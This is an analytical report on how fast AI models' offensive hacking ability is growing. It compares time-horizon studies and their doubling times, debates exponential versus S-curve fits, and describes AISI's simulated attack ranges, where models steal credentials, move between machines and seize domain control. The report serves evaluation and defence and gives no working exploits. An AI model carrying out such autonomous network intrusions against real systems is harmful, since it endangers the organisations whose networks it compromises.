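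*Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, describes the design of the Lyptus study. Lyptus used seven benchmarks, the five from Peters's study plus CyberGym and CVEBench, which tests the ability to exploit known flaws in web applications. Ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the completion times for 291 tasks. The study covers 15 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to several from early 2026, with a budget of two million tokens per attempt.

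GPT-5.3-Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months across all models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. The two leading models were above both fitted trend lines.

A rough calculation reproduces the longer figure. The Decoder gives GPT-2 a horizon of 30 seconds, and 3.2 hours is 11,520 seconds:

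11,520 / 30 = 384, and log₂ 384 ≈ 8.6 doublings

84 months / 8.6 ≈ 9.8 months per doubling

The match confirms that the published numbers are consistent with each other, but it uses only the first and last models, so it doesn't show how steady the growth was in between.

The trend since 2019 is the less informative of the two. Only three of the 15 models date from before 2024, and a 30-second horizon is in the range of the simplest exercises, such as writing one terminal command. The trend therefore combines two quite different skills, writing a command and breaking into a system.

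The time horizons of early models are also very hard to estimate. Peters found a doubling time of about five months over nearly the same years, with the horizon reaching six minutes in mid-2025. Traced back to GPT-2's release in February 2019, his trend line implies a horizon of about a hundredth of a second, well below the shortest task in his set. Lyptus puts the same model at 30 seconds. Much of the difference between the doubling times of five months and 9.8 months probably comes from the early models, where the data are poorest.

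The studies also disagree about mid-2025. Working backwards from Lyptus's 3.2 hours in early 2026, at one doubling per 5.7 months, gives the best models of mid-2025 a horizon of a little over an hour, about 12 times the six minutes in Peters's study. The gap suggests that Peters's use of winning teams' times and his tight limit on tool calls lowered his estimate, but the two studies differ too much in human times and budget to show which choice mattered more.

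A separate estimate from early 2025 supports the higher level. *Cyber Apocalypse*, a March 2025 hacking competition, attracted 8,129 human teams, of which 3,994 solved at least one challenge. The organisers of its AI track used the results to calculate a 50% horizon of about one hour of effort by a median participant (*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, 2025). A median participant is slower than a winning team, and several AI teams competed with their own scaffolds, so both the human baseline and the effort put into the agents favour a longer horizon than in Peters's study.

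### How the estimates compare

The table sets the hacking estimates beside two for software engineering. The last row is AISI's own calculation from METR's data.

| Estimate | Threshold | Period | Budget per attempt | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking | 50% and 80% | Up to November 2025 | 2.5 million tokens | 8 months |
| AISI, hacking | 80% | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months |
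| Peters, hacking | 50% | 2019 to mid-2025 | At most 25 tool calls on harder tasks | About 5 months |
| Lyptus, hacking | 50% | 2019 to early 2026 | 2 million tokens | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, hacking | 50% | 2024 to early 2026 | 2 million tokens | 5.7 months |
| Kwa and colleagues, software | 50% | 2019 to 2025 | METR's own settings | 6.8 months |
| METR's data, software | 80% | Late 2024 to spring 2026 | METR's own settings | 4.2 months |

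The choice of period affects the estimates most. Lyptus's two doubling times are based on the same tasks, human times and budget, but one is 1.7 times as long as the other because its period starts five years earlier. Estimates that start in 2024 and run into 2026 differ less, from 4.2 to 5.7 months. That is still a wide range, equivalent to growth of between 4.3-fold and 7.2-fold a year.

The success threshold probably matters less for the doubling time, since AISI's November estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80%. It strongly affects the horizon itself, so AISI's 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 and Lyptus's three hours for Opus 4.6 are not directly comparable. The two hacking studies used token budgets too similar to explain much of the gap between doubling times of 4.7 and 5.7 months, although both budgets are low enough to slow the measured growth.

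The choice of tasks could have biased the estimates in either direction. Lyptus used public benchmarks, so if newer models had seen more of the solutions, its estimate of growth would be too high. But AISI found faster growth on private tasks. One likely reason is that AISI's fit starts later, while Lyptus's includes most of 2024. Each fit also depends on only a few leading models, and the two groups tested different ones. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which covers much of the difference from Lyptus's estimate.

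The last row gives the closest comparison with software engineering. Using METR's results from o1-preview (OpenAI's first reasoning model) onwards, AISI found that the 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The corresponding figure for hacking was 4.7 months before Mythos Preview. Given the uncertainty in both estimates, there is no good evidence that hacking skill grew at a different rate from programming skill over this period.

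According to The Decoder, AISI regards better hacking as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. The similar growth rates fit this view but support it only weakly, because the two series include many of the same models and a company that trained its models specifically for both skills could produce the same pattern.

Horizons were still shorter for hacking than for software tasks. METR gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, nearly four times Lyptus's 3.2 hours for hacking. At the recent pace, a fourfold gap corresponds to nine to eleven months of progress. Some of the gap may come from the test settings. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave it ten million tokens. METR also bases its human times on a capable newcomer to the code, while Lyptus uses specialists, who should finish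 faster and so produce shorter horizons.

### Combining benchmarks after saturation

When models have solved nearly all the long tasks in a set, evaluators can still measure growth by adding harder ones. Epoch AI did this in June 2026 by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. It adapted its general capabilities index, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from the same scores. Evaluators can therefore add a new benchmark to extend the scale upwards without testing every older model on it.

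On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). If the index trend matches AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a seven-month lead means a horizon about 2.8 times as long as expected. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, improved only modestly on Mythos Preview.

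Mythos Preview's larger lead on Epoch AI's index seems to conflict with AISI's finding that it and GPT-5.5 were nearly level on expert tasks. Two things explain most of the conflict. First, many of the benchmarks initially used to compare the models were close to saturation, which hid the difference. Second, an early internal version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. AISI also found that a newer version did better than the one it had tested first.

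The index includes AISI's task scores and some of Lyptus's results, so it does not independently confirm the horizon studies. It also goes beyond self-contained tasks. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym and a set of financial programs on the Ethereum blockchain, but some comes from AISI's simulated networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack.

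## Whether the growth is exponential

Exponential growth means a constant doubling time, which would put the leading models on a straight line when plotted over time on a logarithmic scale. It need not be fast, since a time horizon that doubled every five years would still grow exponentially. A horizon that rose from one hour to ten in a year and then stopped would not fit this pattern, despite its rapid initial rise.

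A single exponential fits the growth in AI models' offensive cyber capability poorly, because the estimated doubling time has not stayed constant. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months when measuring from 2019 but 5.7 months when measuring from 2024, and AISI's estimate fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. It is harder to tell whether growth since late 2024 has been exponential at a new, faster rate.

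### Rival curves

| Curve | Doubling time | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Single exponential | Constant throughout | The same rate from any starting date |
| One-off change of slope | Falls once, around late 2024, then stays constant | Two straight stretches, with new models staying on the steeper one |
| Faster than exponential | Keeps shrinking | Each doubling takes less time than the last, with no single turning point |
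| Isolated jumps | Returns to its old value after each jump | Later models rise in parallel with the old line, but above it |
| S-curve | Eventually lengthens without limit | New models fall further and further below the line |

Exponential and faster-than-exponential growth are hard to tell apart over a year or two. Suppose a time horizon first doubles in 4.7 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After a year it has grown 7.0-fold, compared with 5.9-fold at a constant doubling time. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, far too wide to distinguish these results. After two years, the horizon has grown 110-fold with shrinking doubling times and 34-fold with a constant one. The shrinking doubling times would produce an infinite horizon after 47 months, so growth can't follow that curve indefinitely.

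The best evidence for a one-off change comes from measures of general capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the models released up to a certain date, tested how well each predicted results over the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. On three of four measures, including METR's time horizon, two separate straight lines predicted best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and was two to three times as steep. However, several curves that steepen continuously predicted nearly as well on individual measures.

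The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. Epoch AI notes that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by trial and error. Capture-the-flag tasks can be checked and trained on in the same way, so models' hacking ability may well have accelerated too.

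The size of the acceleration depends on the measure. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024, and Epoch AI's general index grew 90% faster from April 2024. The drop in AISI's doubling time from eight months to 4.7 months is a 70% increase in the growth rate.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue for an S-curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted one to METR's time-horizon data on 15 leading models up to November 2025 and estimated that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. Their method minimises errors in minutes rather than in log-minutes, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, dominate the fit. Overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon a hundredfold is an error of about three minutes, while a 10% error on GPT-5's horizon is 14 minutes.

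A later model soon exceeded the ceiling that curve implied. An S-curve of this type reaches exactly half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR estimated a horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5, which was released two months after that point, so the implied ceiling is about four and a half hours at most. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and even the lowest of METR's corrected estimates for it is above five hours.

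Ge and colleagues also propose a model that is harder to dismiss, which treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of several staggered S-curves grows exponentially at first and then levels off. On a logarithmic scale, the total growth rate is the sum of the components' rates, so in this simplified version it can only fall as each component levels off. In the version they fitted to the data, growth can also speed up, because the reasoning multiplier has no effect on older AI models.

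In the fitted version, the base model's inflection point came in November 2024 and the one for reasoning was due in June 2026. Its forecast diverges from METR's exponential only after about July 2026, by which time the leading models had become very hard to measure. Two later OpenAI models completed AISI's Zero Energy range, which suggests that progress continued, but a range result does not give a time horizon. Ge and colleagues argue that the data cannot rule out a plateau, not that they rule out exponential growth. The plateau would come once reasoning levels off, unless another breakthrough replaces it.

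Moss's reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, supports that narrower claim. Four trajectories fit the results up to December 2025 about equally well: a straight line on the logarithmic scale, two curves that steepen and one that levels off. A METR researcher replied that including older models, back to GPT-2, would favour the straight line or a slightly steepening curve. Moss added them, and the four still fitted almost equally well. However, the curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the others all do eventually.

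### The test on AISI's data

When AISI left out any one model, the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is good evidence about the speed of growth but weak evidence that the growth is exponential, because growth with a slowly changing doubling time would pass the same check. The data also cover only about 15 months, from late 2024 to February 2026, or roughly three doublings. AISI calls the exponential an imperfect model and says it is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

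Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could have been stronger evidence on whether the growth is exponential, since both were well above the trend line. But they solved nearly all of AISI's six longest tasks, none of which takes an expert more than 12 hours, so their time horizons are hard to estimate. If a model solves every task, a longer horizon always fits the results slightly better, and the best estimate is infinite. If it fails only a few short tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the shape assumed for the curve of success rate against task length, far beyond the longest task.

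Solving all six long tasks is also only limited evidence of a model's horizon. On METR's software tasks, models tend to solve a given task either every time or never, so repeated attempts add little information. If the same holds for hacking, six tasks provide roughly six observations. A model with an 80% chance of solving each task would solve all six 26% of the time (0.8⁶), and a model with a 95% chance would do so 74% of the time. The result therefore favours the stronger model by less than three to one, even though the two models would have very different horizons.

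Task length is also a rough guide to difficulty. Moss estimates that a software task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for models as an average task 4.7 times as long. If hacking tasks vary as much, the average difficulty of six of them would typically differ from the average for tasks of their length by a factor of 1.9, or nearly one doubling.

AISI's results therefore support steady exponential growth from late 2024 to February 2026, but not a particular curve after that. Models with horizons of 100 and 1,000 hours would both solve almost everything in the suite, so the results can't distinguish a slowdown from an acceleration. Other test makers have the same problem. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

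There is slight evidence that Mythos Preview was an isolated jump, because the gain that followed it was small. Mythos 5, released two months later, completed 36.7% of runs on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. But two months is too short to establish a new growth rate, and both Mythos models come from the same company.

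### How much the fitting matters

METR's software results show how far a horizon near the ceiling can move without any change in the model. In its March 2026 analysis of modelling choices, METR recalculated the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 in several ways:

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
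| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The large drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from leaving out a group of five public tasks in machine-learning research, on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Using other reasonable curve shapes lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR had also just fixed an error in its program, an unintended penalty on steep curves, which had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

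Correcting the task lengths lowers the horizon from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes, which removes 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at a doubling time of 4.2 months. That is too little to undo a rise from seconds to hours, but it could remove an upward bend at the end of the curve. The correction barely changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Because it lowers only the latest part of the curve, it weakens the case for faster-than-exponential growth more than the case for exponential growth.

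METR regards the choice of tasks as a larger source of uncertainty than any of these calculations. The critique *How to game the METR plot* gives an example from the original study, which had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. In a discussion of another critique, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, someone replying on METR's behalf accepted that there were too few long tasks and that METR could not accurately measure the horizon of Opus 4.6.

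### Points and hours

Epoch AI's general capability index has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year since 2024, while time horizons have multiplied. One chart looks like steady progress and the other like an explosion, but most of the difference is in the scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

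Here C is the model's capability in index points, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong from weak models. METR's formula has the same form, with ln h in place of C and ln t in place of D. An index point is therefore like a step in the logarithm of the horizon, so adding a fixed number of points multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor, just as each extra point of earthquake magnitude means ten times the ground motion.

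When it launched the index, Epoch AI found that about five points corresponded to one doubling of METR's horizon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points by definition, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has 154. That 24-point gain corresponds to 4.8 doublings of the horizon, or 28-fold growth in 17 months. The score itself rose 18%, but that percentage is meaningless because the index has no true zero.

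*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that neither scale measures capability itself. The time people need for a task may rise exponentially as the task gets harder for them, in which case steady improvement by a model would produce exponential growth in its horizon. The essay adds that treating the horizon as capability would, oddly, make the update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined, because METR put their horizons at 293 and 719 minutes.

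The same essay suggests that the acceleration of 2024 could partly be an artefact. METR's suite combines very short software actions with longer tasks. A long task requires many correct steps, so a small improvement at each step can raise the success rate sharply. As models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, steady progress would have looked like a speed-up. Epoch AI's index may have a similar problem, because benchmarks released since 2024 separate models more sharply than older benchmarks do. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive, but the two measures may not be independent evidence of acceleration. AISI's suite also runs from simple tasks to long ones, so part of the acceleration it shows could have the same cause.

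Hours of expert work are still a sensible unit for hacking, since an attacker without AI would have to supply or pay for them. Researchers can test whether the time horizon, measured in those hours, grows exponentially, but the claim that capability itself does so has no definite meaning until someone specifies a scale.

In May 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the general index to argue, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend". On Epoch AI's cyber index, which is built the same way, the model was about seven months ahead of trend, so the choice of scale does not explain why it looked more exceptional in hacking. Both findings can be right, because a general index averages over many skills. Marcus also suggested that recent techniques work best where software can verify the result. If so, we would expect larger gains in hacking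 than in most other work.

Marcus also objected that METR's chart requires only 50% success, and that models still had plenty of room for improvement on its tasks at 80%. This objection is fair for software engineering but does not apply to AISI's hacking suite, which already used an 80% threshold. Mythos Preview solved all of that suite's longest tasks on every attempt.

### Extrapolations and forecasts

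Lyptus's figure of 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 is a convenient starting point for an extrapolation. After m months at a doubling time of D months, the horizon is:

h = 3.2 × 2^(m/D) hours

The table applies this to three measured doubling times. The 12-hour column shows when the horizon would pass AISI's longest task, and 170 hours is roughly a month of full-time work.

| Doubling time | Horizon in February 2027 | Passes 12 hours | Reaches 170 hours |
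|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months (Lyptus, since 2019) | 7.5 hours | September 2027 | October 2030 |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus, since 2024) | 13.8 hours | January 2027 | November 2028 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, since late 2024) | 18.8 hours | November 2026 | May 2028 |

The last row needs the most caution. It applies a growth rate from AISI's tasks at 80% success to a starting value from Lyptus's tasks at 50% success. That is valid only if horizons on both suites grow at the same rate and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays constant. METR's March analysis gives some support for the second assumption. Its fitted curves predicted held-out results better when all models shared one slope, which fixes that ratio, than when each model had its own. Those were software tasks, however, and the gap between Peters's and Lyptus's estimates for mid-2025, a factor of about 12, is a reason not to treat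 the two hacking suites as interchangeable.

Over one year, the starting value matters more than the growth rate. The fastest rate in the table gives a horizon 2.5 times as long as the slowest. The Decoder reports a horizon of 10.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex with a larger token budget. If we started from that value instead, a doubling time of 5.7 months would give 45 hours by February 2027. Over several years, the growth rate matters more, as the gap of more than two years in the last column shows.

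Forecasts that assumed a constant growth rate have mostly been too low. Kwa and colleagues expected AI systems to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, based on a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, time horizons would have grown about 2.5-fold in the next nine months. METR reported in January 2026 that they had grown about sixfold, which corresponds to a doubling every three and a half months. In hacking, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both the eight-month doubling trend and the 4.7-month trend that replaced it.

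Anthropic's forecast of how long its lead would last did not hold up well either. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. The forecast was off by less than it first appeared, because that comparison used the early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

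In all these misses, progress was faster than forecast, but the period included the arrival of reasoning models, so they are weak evidence that the next forecast will also be too low. Marcus calls the opposite mistake, expecting exponential growth to continue, the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby doubles its weight in its first four months, and nobody expects that to continue until college. He says the doublings in AI could be ended by constraints such as shortages of energy and chips. His argument shows that the exponential must end, but not when, and the S-curve that placed the turning point in June 2025 was wrong within months.

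## Attacks on simulated company networks

In spring 2026, the best models solved nearly all of AISI's short tasks, but cyber ranges could still distinguish between the leading models. A model that can solve the short tasks may fail on a range because it plans badly, cannot recover from a mistake or loses track of its progress between steps.

### Planning and recovery

A capture-the-flag task gives the model one program or website, with the flag behind a flaw in it. On a range, the model gets an objective and a network of machines, and has to decide which machines to examine and in what order. A run can also use up to 100 million tokens, more than the model can keep in context, so the scaffold condenses the earlier part of the record as the run goes on, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). If a useful detail, such as a password, is lost in condensing,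 the model may have to find it again.

An attack with more steps also has more places to fail. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model gets one try at each, with an independent 95% chance of success. It would complete the whole attack 19% of the time (0.95³²). With a 99% chance at each step, it would do so 72% of the time. But if the 95% model can recognise a failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, its chance per step rises to 99.75%, and it completes the attack 92% of the time. In this idealised case, allowing one retry per step helps more than cutting the error rate from 5% to 1%. Real failures are less independent, since a model that misunderstands a system will often misunderstand it again. Still, small error rates compound over many steps, so a model could solve nearly every short task and rarely finish a range.

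### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step range. According to The Decoder, its roughly 20 machines sit in four subnets (separate sections of a network), and the agent starts without any passwords. The agent has to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database, which requires stealing credentials, moving between machines and working out what unfamiliar software does. AISI groups the steps into nine milestones so it can also score incomplete runs.

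The steps vary widely in length. AISI's paper on its ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack but only about six for the first 22 steps. The last ten would therefore take about eight hours, or 48 minutes each on average, compared with 16 minutes for the earlier ones. A model that completes two thirds of the steps has therefore done less than half of the work. AISI's later posts put the whole attack at 20 hours, so these human times are rough estimates.

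Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of system that runs physical equipment in places such as factories and power plants. Part of the route goes through ordinary IT systems, which matters for interpreting the results.

### Results up to May 2026

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, the oldest, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Each generation outperformed the previous one on the same token budget. No model finished the range, and the best single run completed 22 steps. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven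 steps and never more than three, but they were the first to complete any step reliably.

Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of The Last Ones when AISI allowed it up to 100 million tokens. With the same limit, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April 2026 and was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of its ten runs.

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps comes from ten uneven runs. Three runs completed all 32 steps, and the other seven averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. The three complete runs account for roughly four fifths of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6.

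Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower in April. It got stuck in the IT sections of the range, so AISI cautions that the result does not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. According to Epoch AI, every other model AISI had tried on Cooling Tower by then had failed all ten of its runs.

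With so few runs, the rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their 20 runs succeeded, the newer one would have at least six of the nine by chance almost one time in five. The Cooling Tower result and the newer version's higher scores on exploit benchmarks make a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new model release. Measurements that use one data point per model name can miss such jumps.

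Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs on The Last Ones, while AISI's May post gives three of ten and does not mention the earlier figure. The two results may come from different versions of the model. AISI's post calls it GPT-5.5, but The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* labels the model in the accompanying chart GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Epoch AI's notes on another benchmark list as a separate entry.

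The discrepancy between two and three successes in ten runs hardly matters for judging capability. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its runs would get exactly two successes in ten about 28% of the time and exactly three about 25%. Either result is consistent with a model that usually fails this range but can complete it without help.

### Zero Energy

By April 2026, AISI was warning that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer separate the strongest models or reveal trends. It then built a series of harder ranges, and published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026.

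Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The network has three domains, for corporate systems, management and research. Each has its own accounts and administrators, so control of one does not automatically give control of the others. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and protection software runs on the machines.

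The model has to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. To prove this, it must submit the scrambled form in which the domain stores the administrator's password. AISI gave the models this objective but no hints or internet access.

| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Company network | Industrial control system | Hardened company network |
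| Planned route | 32 steps | 7 steps | None |
| Defences | None active | None active | Automated protection, no human or AI response |
| First success reported | April 2026 | May 2026 | December 2026 |

The biggest difference in design is that Zero Energy has no planned route. The builders of The Last Ones planted its weaknesses and knew that the attack was possible. The NCSC's review of Zero Energy found no complete path to the objective, according to a summary cited in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Until a model succeeded, a failure on Zero Energy could have meant either that the model was too weak or that the range was impossible.

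GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure problem unrelated to the model cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model, was also the quickest. Its median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra, and it cost less than half as much.

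Such consistent success is unlikely to be luck. A model with a 75% chance of solving this network would succeed in 12 out of 12 independent runs only about 3% of the time. However, all the runs used the same network, so they don't show how often the models would succeed on a different one.

### What was new in the problem-solving

On the hardened systems, the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they learned on different systems, according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security. They also built their own tools and repaired ones that did not work. The work drew on cryptography, operating systems and network protocol analysis. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving.

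The comparison with earlier ranges is complicated because a model could finish The Last Ones by finding and using weaknesses that the builders had planted, so it had less need for original research. Some earlier models might also have tried such research if the range had required it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that at least one recent model could not do enough original research to succeed, but they do not show when the ability first appeared.

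The result is relevant to how OpenAI classifies its models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The attack on Zero Energy closely resembles the second criterion, though it took place in a simulation. In AISI's view, the behaviour it saw supports OpenAI's assessment that both Astra models meet the threshold, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

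### How much the limits matter

The most serious limit of these tests is the absence of human defenders, largely because the models took so long. At the median, GPT-6.2 Astra needed most of a day and GPT-6 Astra nearly two days, which would have given an alert security team many hours to intervene. Testing hypotheses on live systems also involves failed attempts, which can leave traces. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that such attacks would be detectable but that detection helps only if defenders react in time, Diario TI reports.

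Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes experiments with dynamic cyber ranges, in which a second AI agent defends the network. The defender blocked some attacks, but others succeeded. Alias Robotics claims that static ranges, which have no defender, severely underestimate real-world risk. This is doubtful for the success rate of a given attack, since attacking is normally easier without a defender. More plausibly, static ranges fail to show how an attacking model would adapt to opposition, which neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy tested.

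The models' starting position also weakens the result, but not as much. AISI meant them to begin outside the protected part of the network and break into its external machines first. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine, although they still had no passwords. Mathur quotes AISI as calling this "assumed compromise", the term for a test that begins as if an attacker had already got in.

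The runs therefore provide no evidence that the models could have entered Zero Energy from outside. They are still strong evidence of what the models can do once inside, which is also what The Last Ones measures. If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same configuration, the error alone didn't make the range easy, because that model never solved it. The models also arguably did find a way in that the builders had not planned, since AISI's own review had missed the fault. The next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation between parts of the network, and AISI will test models from two starting positions, one outside and one inside.

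The simulated network lacked some protections. AISI turned off a group of Windows security features because they did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. One of these features was Credential Guard, which isolates stored login secrets from the rest of the operating system. Attackers often use stolen login secrets to move through a company's network, so turning it off could have made the attack easier. The machines also lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards. A fully updated network with Credential Guard running might have closed some of the routes the models used, but finding out how many would require a new test.

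The simulated company also differed from real ones in ways that do not all favour the attacker. It was small and ran everything on its own premises, whereas AISI notes that most organisations rely on cloud services to manage users' identities and on cloud-based security tools. Attacking such organisations might require different skills, and Zero Energy provides no evidence about those. But the range lacked the old and poorly maintained systems that accumulate in real companies and often give attackers a way in. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

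The models also ran without cyber safeguards, which affects what ordinary customers could do with them but not the evidence about their capability. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber help, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

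AISI also calls the objective narrow, because the models only had to recover one piece of login data. A criminal would still have to find valuable files and steal or encrypt them. This limitation seems minor, since an attacker with administrative control of the research domain would already have overcome most of the obstacles to stealing or encrypting files.

### What the NCSC concluded

Haigh responded for the NCSC in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He warned against reading too much into the test, but considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own.

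This conclusion rests on both the Zero Energy result and what the NCSC knows about security practices in British organisations, which is often discouraging. The argument is strongest for a company with weaker controls than Zero Energy and nobody watching its network. A model could well succeed there if it had already got inside and no safeguards stopped it. The result gives much less reason to expect success against a company with a capable security team, and it can't show what share of companies are vulnerable.

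The NCSC told organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It advised them to remove unnecessary connections to the internet, fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and rehearse how they would isolate and recover their systems. It also advised them to take systems that nobody can update or monitor off the internet, and to assume until then that an attacker may already be inside. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but he thought organisations now needed to follow it more urgently.

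### Why ranges do not give a growth rate

No publicly released model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, solved the much harder Zero Energy in every uninterrupted run. A growth rate can't be calculated from these results, because the two ranges don't share a scale of difficulty. AISI could estimate the human time for The Last Ones from its planned steps, though its published figures range from 14 to 20 hours. It can't do the same for Zero Energy, which has no planned steps.

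All-or-nothing results are also a poor measure of how much a model has improved. If ten steps were hard in the idealised attack with independent steps, a model with a 60% chance at each would complete the attack in 0.6% of runs, while one with a 99% chance would do so in 90%. A single obstacle could produce an even sharper change, because a model that learned to overcome it would go from never finishing to always finishing, even if its other skills had not improved.

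The same advance looks less abrupt on a test with graded results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, its own test of longer operations. The average success rate rose from 27% to 59%, so the odds of success roughly quadrupled. This large gain is independent evidence of a real advance between the two models. However, GPT-5.6 Sol could already complete some long operations, so its complete failure on Zero Energy doesn't mean that it couldn't carry out long attacks.

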